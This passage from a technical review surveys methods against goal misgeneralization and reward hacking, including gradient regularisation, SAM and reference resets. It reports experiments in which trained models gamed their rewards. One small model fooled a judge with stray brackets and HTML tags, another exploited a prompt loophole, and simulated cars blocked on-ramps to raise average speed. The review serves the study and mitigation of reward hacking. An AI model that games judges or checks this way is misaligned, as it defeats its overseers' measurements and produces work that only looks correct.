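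Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for goals. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy conflicts with the intended goal in a fraction $q$ of training levels, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most $q$ in average reward, so training that stops within $q$ of the optimum can produce that agent. In their experiments, for ordinary training to learn the intended goal, conflicting levels had to make up about 10% of training levels in two environments and about 1% in a third.

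In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure by placing the coin at a random position in 2% of levels, but they tested no smaller share except zero. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Designers can also give rare conflicts more weight in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all versions of this method worked when 1% of levels contained a conflict, and some worked with fewer. When the original levels contained no conflicts, the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels to create them. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than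 ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward inaccurately.

Group labels serve a similar purpose in classification. They record each example's suspected spurious attribute, such as the background behind a bird, so designers can train on whichever group has the highest loss. In the two-feature model, the spurious rule's loss on the group with the flipped sign is 2 however rare that group is, but its average loss is only 0.02 when $q=0.01$. If the group is empty, designers have no examples to reweight, but if they know the attribute they can still create some, for instance by pasting birds onto random backgrounds.

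Unlabelled examples may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there, and went on to pursue the coin. Such levels show that two goals call for different behaviour, but choosing between them requires something else, such as an assumption built into the learning method.

Reweighting and extra labelled examples work only if the labels or rewards are right in the cases where the rules disagree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A learned proxy reward can also have flat but incorrect maxima, and training harder on the cases where the rules disagree would then reinforce the mistake.

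## Does flattening the reward landscape prevent reward hacking?

Flattening the reward landscape can prevent reward hacking if the hack depends on a sharp peak in the proxy reward. It has worked in several experiments with small language models, but in one independent test it only delayed the hacking.

Without protection, reward hacking can be almost total. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model checks each answer. In one experiment, an imperfect checker accepted 69.5% of test answers before training and 99.4% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. About 98% of the answers accepted after training were wrong.

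The usual protection is a KL penalty, but it also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead tried to steer training towards answers that the proxy reward scores accurately. They measure accuracy by the preference loss, which is the cross-entropy loss of the proxy when it predicts which of two answers the true reward favours. Ideally, training would subtract this loss from the proxy reward. But measuring it on the policy's current answers would take new comparisons throughout training, so they penalise the gradient instead. Let $\phi$ be the policy's parameters and $J(\phi)$ its expected proxy reward. Training then maximises

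$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is gradient-norm regularisation, as described earlier, with the norm squared and a reward in place of a loss.

### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

A gradient penalty favours flat maxima of the expected proxy reward. To connect parameters with outputs, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the policy outputs a continuous action, such as the force on a robot's joint. The network sets the average action, and the policy adds normally distributed noise $Z$. Changing the parameters shifts the average action, so if no small parameter change lowers the reward much, the resulting shifts in the action don't either.

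Suppose that shifting the action by up to $D$ lowers the expected proxy reward by at most $\Delta$, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Call two actions a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. The probability $P$ that two actions drawn from the policy form a sharp pair then satisfies

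$$P\le 2\Pr(\|Z\|>r),\qquad r=\frac1\beta\left(\frac K\delta-\frac{\Delta}{D}\right)-\frac D2-\mathbb E\|Z\|$$

as long as $r$ is positive. For example, let the action be a single number with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and let $K=4$, $\delta=1$, $\beta=2$ and $D=1$. If $\Delta=1$, the formula allows $P$ to be as high as 0.46. At a flatter maximum with $\Delta=0.1$, $P$ can be at most 0.07.

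Sharp pairs are errors if the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that the true rewards of two actions differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Let $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one answer to the other. The proxy's preference loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

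provided that $K>L\delta$. With $K=4$ and $L\delta=1$, the proxy gives one answer in each sharp pair a probability of at least 98.2% of being the better one, when the correct probability is at most 73.1%. If $P=0.1$, the excess loss is at least 0.013. The formula uses a simple inequality that understates the loss here, and calculating the loss directly gives at least 0.051. A proxy that rated every pair as a toss-up would have a loss of 0.69.

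This is a lower bound on the proxy's error, so reducing $P$ removes one source of error but does not guarantee that the proxy is accurate. Suppose a judge gives full marks to every answer longer than 2,000 words. There are no sharp pairs among these answers, so the lower bound on excess loss is zero, although many of the answers may be wrong.

The step from parameters to actions also has a gap. Let $M$ be the matrix of derivatives of the average action with respect to the parameters, and suppose the maximum is flat within a distance $\mathcal E$. The theorem gives an upper bound on $D$ of about $\|M\|\mathcal E$, but guaranteeing stability requires a lower bound. To a first approximation, that lower bound is $\mathcal E$ times the smallest singular value of $M$, which can be far below $\|M\|$.

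For language models, the argument is only an analogy, because they choose from a finite set of words and there is no obvious distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, where answers with similar meanings should lie close together.

Even with a good measure of distance, the correct reward can differ sharply between similar answers. The answers "$x=3$" and "$x=-3$" differ by one character, but if only one of them solves the equation, a proxy reward should score them very differently. A method that removed all sharp differences between similar answers would make that proxy worse. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in reasoning tasks the true reward could arguably be non-zero only for a single answer in a specific format, which would violate the Lipschitz assumption.

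However, a reward can be sharp in the outputs without being sharp in the parameters. A model that is good at algebra will still write "$x=3$" after a small change to its weights. The gradient penalty acts on the parameters, so it can help on mathematics even though the theorem's assumption about outputs doesn't hold there.

### Experiments with reward models and judges

Ackermann and colleagues trained open Qwen 2.5 models on two main tasks. For one of them, AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, they trained a reward model on the preferences of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. GPT-4.1-Nano also compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, so the target in this task was GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences.

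For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the experimenters used a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The experimenters could also measure the target directly, by checking final answers against the known ones, and they ran the training again with this exact check in place of the judge.

The table gives win rates against the reference answers for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, all in percent. Sizes refer to the model being trained, in billions of parameters.

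| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | GSM8K with exact check, 0.5B | GSM8K with exact check, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
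| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularisation did best in every column. Without regularisation, the 1.5B model trained against the judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9% accuracy, the clearest case of hacking. In a similar run, the 0.5B model exploited the judge by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags to its answers. Gradient regularisation kept the 1.5B model's accuracy at 67.8%, 12 points higher than with the KL penalty. The same model reached 75.7% with the exact check, so gradient regularisation did not make up for all of the judge's errors.

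The comparison has some weaknesses. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so the figures show how good the policy became before stopping, but not whether hacking would have set in later. On the mathematics tasks, they didn't tune the strength of the gradient penalty or the KL penalty, so the KL penalty might have done better with another setting. The runs with gradient regularisation also used a higher learning rate than the others, because it worked better for that method.

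Gradient regularisation also helped when an exact check, rather than a faulty judge, scored the answers. A GSM8K answer could earn 2 points for being correct and up to 3 for its format, and models trained without regularisation focused too much on format. Models trained with it earned slightly less format reward but were more accurate.

A 1.5B model reached 57.6% accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems, with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without it. On the types of question where the starting model scored below 20%, accuracy without regularisation peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and fell to 14.3% after 1,000. With regularisation, it rose to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline as a kind of reward hacking, in which the model concentrates on easy questions. But the correctness reward was accurate in this experiment, so the result may show only that the penalty makes training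 more stable.

The method also works better when it departs from the theory. Its update uses the finite-difference estimate described earlier, which takes a second gradient after a small move in the parameters. In theory, the second gradient should use new answers, because the policy would write slightly different ones after the move, but Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old answers. In a small test on summarisation, with one run per setting, the best win rate was 58.4% with the old answers and 53.0% with new ones. New answers make the gradient estimate noisier, which may explain the difference. With the settings used in the mathematics experiments, the update was the second gradient alone, as in SAM, but unlike in SAM, the length of the move varied with the first gradient.

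Gradient regularisation adds little to training time because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers. In the MATH experiments, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds, and the update took 0.06 seconds without gradient regularisation and 0.15 with it. Gradient regularisation can also save time by allowing a smaller judge. In one comparison, training with gradient regularisation and a 1.5B judge took 84 minutes and matched the accuracy of ordinary training with a 4B judge, which took 88.

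### Reference resets

Reference resets flatten the landscape indirectly. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but the current policy becomes the new reference model periodically, typically every 200 steps.

In theory, this should be no different from a weaker penalty. If $\tilde R(a)$ is the proxy reward of an answer and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_1(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}$, where $\pi_1$ is the original model. If training reached the best policy in each of $k$ periods, the final probabilities would be proportional to

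$$\pi_1(a)\,e^{k\tilde R(a)/\beta}$$

which is also the best policy for a single penalty of strength $\beta/k$.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the target. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a carefully tuned fixed penalty. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but less than resets. Resets also helped two of three other models, by 8 and 16 points. For the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% with the fixed penalty.

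If resets and a weaker penalty lead to the same best policy, the difference must come from how training gets there. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent's tendency to move toward flat regions, which takes effect mainly after the reward has levelled off. Each reset then holds the policy in the flat region it has just found. Longer periods between resets gave better results, which is consistent with this explanation.

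Explicit gradient regularisation usually did better than resets on AlpacaFarm. For the 3B model, resets reached a win rate of 49.2%, below even the fixed KL penalty. For the 1.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times, with a new starting model and reward model each time. Gradient regularisation had the higher win rate in two runs, at 28.3% against 22.3% for resets and 29.2% against 27.1%. In the run with the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better, at 42.4% against 40.2%. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that hacking was less common there, which would leave less for gradient regularisation to prevent.

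### The gradient norm as a warning sign

Designers might be able to detect hacking from a rise in the gradient norm, without access to the true reward. When the 0.5B model was trained against the GSM8K judge without regularisation, the norm began to rise at about the time hacking started and true accuracy fell.

The summarisation experiments point to the same link. In each period between resets, the gradient norm spiked while the reward climbed quickly, then fell after the reward levelled off. The policy's sharpness and the reward model's preference loss on the policy's current answers fell along with the gradient norm. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest drop in expected reward over 32 random changes to the policy's parameters. In another experiment, strong gradient regularisation brought the preference loss below its value at the start of training, which neither resets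 nor a KL penalty did.

These are correlations within training runs, and the gradient norm would be an unreliable warning of hacking because it also spikes after each reset. The policy was improving during those spikes, so a designer who stopped training at every spike would lose much of the benefit. Hacking could also occur while the norm is small. If the proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum, the norm will be small there, and designers may take this as evidence that the proxy is accurate.

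### Hacks at flat maxima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum, their method could even cause reward hacking by drawing the policy towards it. They saw no sign of this in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with such a maximum.

In the traffic simulation described earlier, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps. A car parked across a ramp still blocks it if its controls are slightly off, while merging smoothly into traffic takes constant, precise adjustment. The hack could therefore be the flatter solution, in which case favoring flat solutions would make the hack more likely.

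The forum post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* and its comments discuss whether hacks tend to be sharp. In an evolution strategy, the trainer adds random noise to a model's parameters many times, scores each altered copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. If the noise is large enough, this raises the average reward over a neighbourhood of the parameters, which is a smoothed version of the reward. In an experiment the post describes, which rewarded short answers, ordinary reinforcement learning typically produced very short responses that did not answer the question, while the evolution strategy produced only a few such responses.

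One commenter doubts that this would hold in general. The commenter argues that reward hacking is a category that matters to people but not a natural one for the model or the reward function, so we have no reason to expect something as simple as sensitivity to parameter changes to distinguish hacks from other behavior. This seems right as a general argument. Using unusual brackets to fool one particular judge may well be a fragile strategy, but that depends on the judge, so fragility has to be checked for each proxy.

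Another comment shows that smoothing by averages is weak protection against proxies with rare, extreme errors. Suppose that one altered copy in 1,000 gets 100 points from a hack, while the others get 1 point each. The average is about 1.1, so a region where every copy gets 2 points looks better. But if the hack were worth 10,000 points, the average would be about 11, and the region with the hack would look better. SAM uses the worst nearby reward, which is 1 in both cases, so the 2-point region would still score higher.

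In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that neither gradient regularisation nor SAM prevented a reward hack they tested. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,379 mathematics problems, using prompts with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward by testing the model without the loophole.

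| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Their method (strictest version) | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |

Gradient regularisation gave about twice the true reward of ordinary training after one pass, but after two passes the true reward was zero for both. Stopping the comparison after one pass would have made flattening look like a solution to reward hacking.

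The loophole may have been a flat maximum, but Deng and colleagues did not measure its sharpness. The penalty may also have been too weak. They don't report tuning its strength, and their learning rate was twice the one Ackermann and colleagues used with gradient regularisation. Deng and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

The paper's own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples of the intended behaviour and records the directions in which the weights change most. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. This preserved the true reward in all three versions the paper tested, but it requires clean examples, whereas gradient regularisation does not.

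### Other ways to flatten a reward

Several other methods flatten a reward or a preference loss, but most address a different problem or have no measure of the true target.

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) supplied the link between parameters and actions that Ackermann and colleagues build on. Lee and Yoon added SAM to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained simulated robots to run or hop. In a simple navigation task, the policy trained with PPO alone took the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while the policy trained with SAM kept a safer distance.

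SAM also made the robots much less sensitive to disturbances. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, random noise in the actions reduced PPO's reward from 4,758 to 1,469, a loss of 69%. With SAM, the reward fell from 6,523 to 4,949, a loss of 24%. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, was 15,193 for PPO and 276 with SAM. SAM also scored higher without noise, so part of its advantage under noise comes from better overall training.

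Lee and Yoon also added random noise to the reward during training and then scored the policies on the clean reward. On HalfCheetah, PPO lost 1,132 points compared with training on the clean reward, and SAM lost 540. Here SAM was more resistant to zero-mean noise, but such noise does not favour any particular hack. In all their tests, Lee and Yoon scored policies on the same reward they trained on, apart from the added noise, so the experiments do not show what happens when the reward itself is wrong.

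Image generation is a better setting for the theory, because images have a natural distance between them. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image fools a classifier. They trained image generators to please a reward model called HPSv2. In place of an image's reward $r(x)$, their method uses an estimate of the lowest reward among similar images:

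$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

An image that scores well only because of a precise pattern of pixels gets a much lower reward under this rule. The method also moves the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward, as SAM does.

Kim and Sim used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, to judge whether the images had really improved. During one training run, sharper rewards correlated with lower scores from both models (−0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and both scores all change during training, so these correlations do not show that sharpness lowered the scores.

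The comparison of training methods is more informative. Training with AlignProp, an existing method, raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, which suggests mild hacking. Training with the flattened reward raised HPSv2 to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Because training optimised HPSv2, the large rise in that score suggests that flattening made training more effective, in addition to any protection against hacking. The other reward models are proxies too, and may share some of HPSv2's errors. Participants in a 17-person study tended to prefer the images produced with the flattened reward, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

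*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, can make even the preferred answer less likely. This can happen because, when training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, much of the freed probability can go to whichever answer was already most likely under the model.

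They attribute this to rapid changes along sharply curved directions, which SAM can dampen. They apply SAM only to the model's output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate on one benchmark rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. The Hessian trace fell by only 11%, so the final minimum was not much flatter.

Luo and colleagues mostly used other language models to judge the answers and did not measure human preferences. They also found that a smaller model refused 72.3% of harmful test prompts before training, 70.8% after DPO, and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. These percentages would fit a test set of 65 prompts, in which case they differ by only a few prompts.

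*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) presents the most recent method. RLVR tends to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve while reducing the variety of its answers. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model can solve more problems than the trained one. The paper therefore applies SAM to the policy's parameters at regular intervals during training.

A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 67.3% of problems within 256 attempts when trained with SAM, compared with 64.8% under ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 15.2% with SAM and 15.6% without it. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures. The model also lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems under ordinary training, but only 2.8% with SAM. The reward checked answers exactly, so the experiment measured the true target but left little room for hacking.

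The table compares these methods with gradient regularisation. None of them changes the reward model itself.

| Work | What the method flattens | Problem | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Proxy reward over the policy's parameters | Reward hacking | Exact answers, a gold reward model, GPT-4.1-Nano |
| Lee and Yoon | Reward over the policy's parameters | Disturbed actions and physics | The simulator's own reward |
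| Kim and Sim | Proxy reward over images and the generator's parameters | Reward hacking | Other reward models, 17 people |
| Luo and colleagues | Preference loss over the output layer's parameters | Preferred answers becoming less likely | Judge models, refusal rates |
| Kim and colleagues | Reward over the policy's parameters | Loss of variety | Exact answers |

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient regularisation against reward hacking in a language model with more than 3 billion parameters. Ackermann et al. and Deng et al. both used models with at most 3 billion. Luo et al. used a larger model but did not study reward hacking.

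Reward hacking does not disappear in larger models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of reference judges checked the same answers. The panel rated the larger models' answers higher. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak model newly credited, and this share grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.

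A larger model may also find different hacks. The 0.5B model fooled its judge with stray brackets and tags, which a small change might undo. A more capable model could write a wrong solution that the judge accepts regardless of wording. Such a hack would work across many similar answers, so the proxy reward could be flat around it. Neither a gradient penalty nor the gradient norm would then reliably reveal the mistake.
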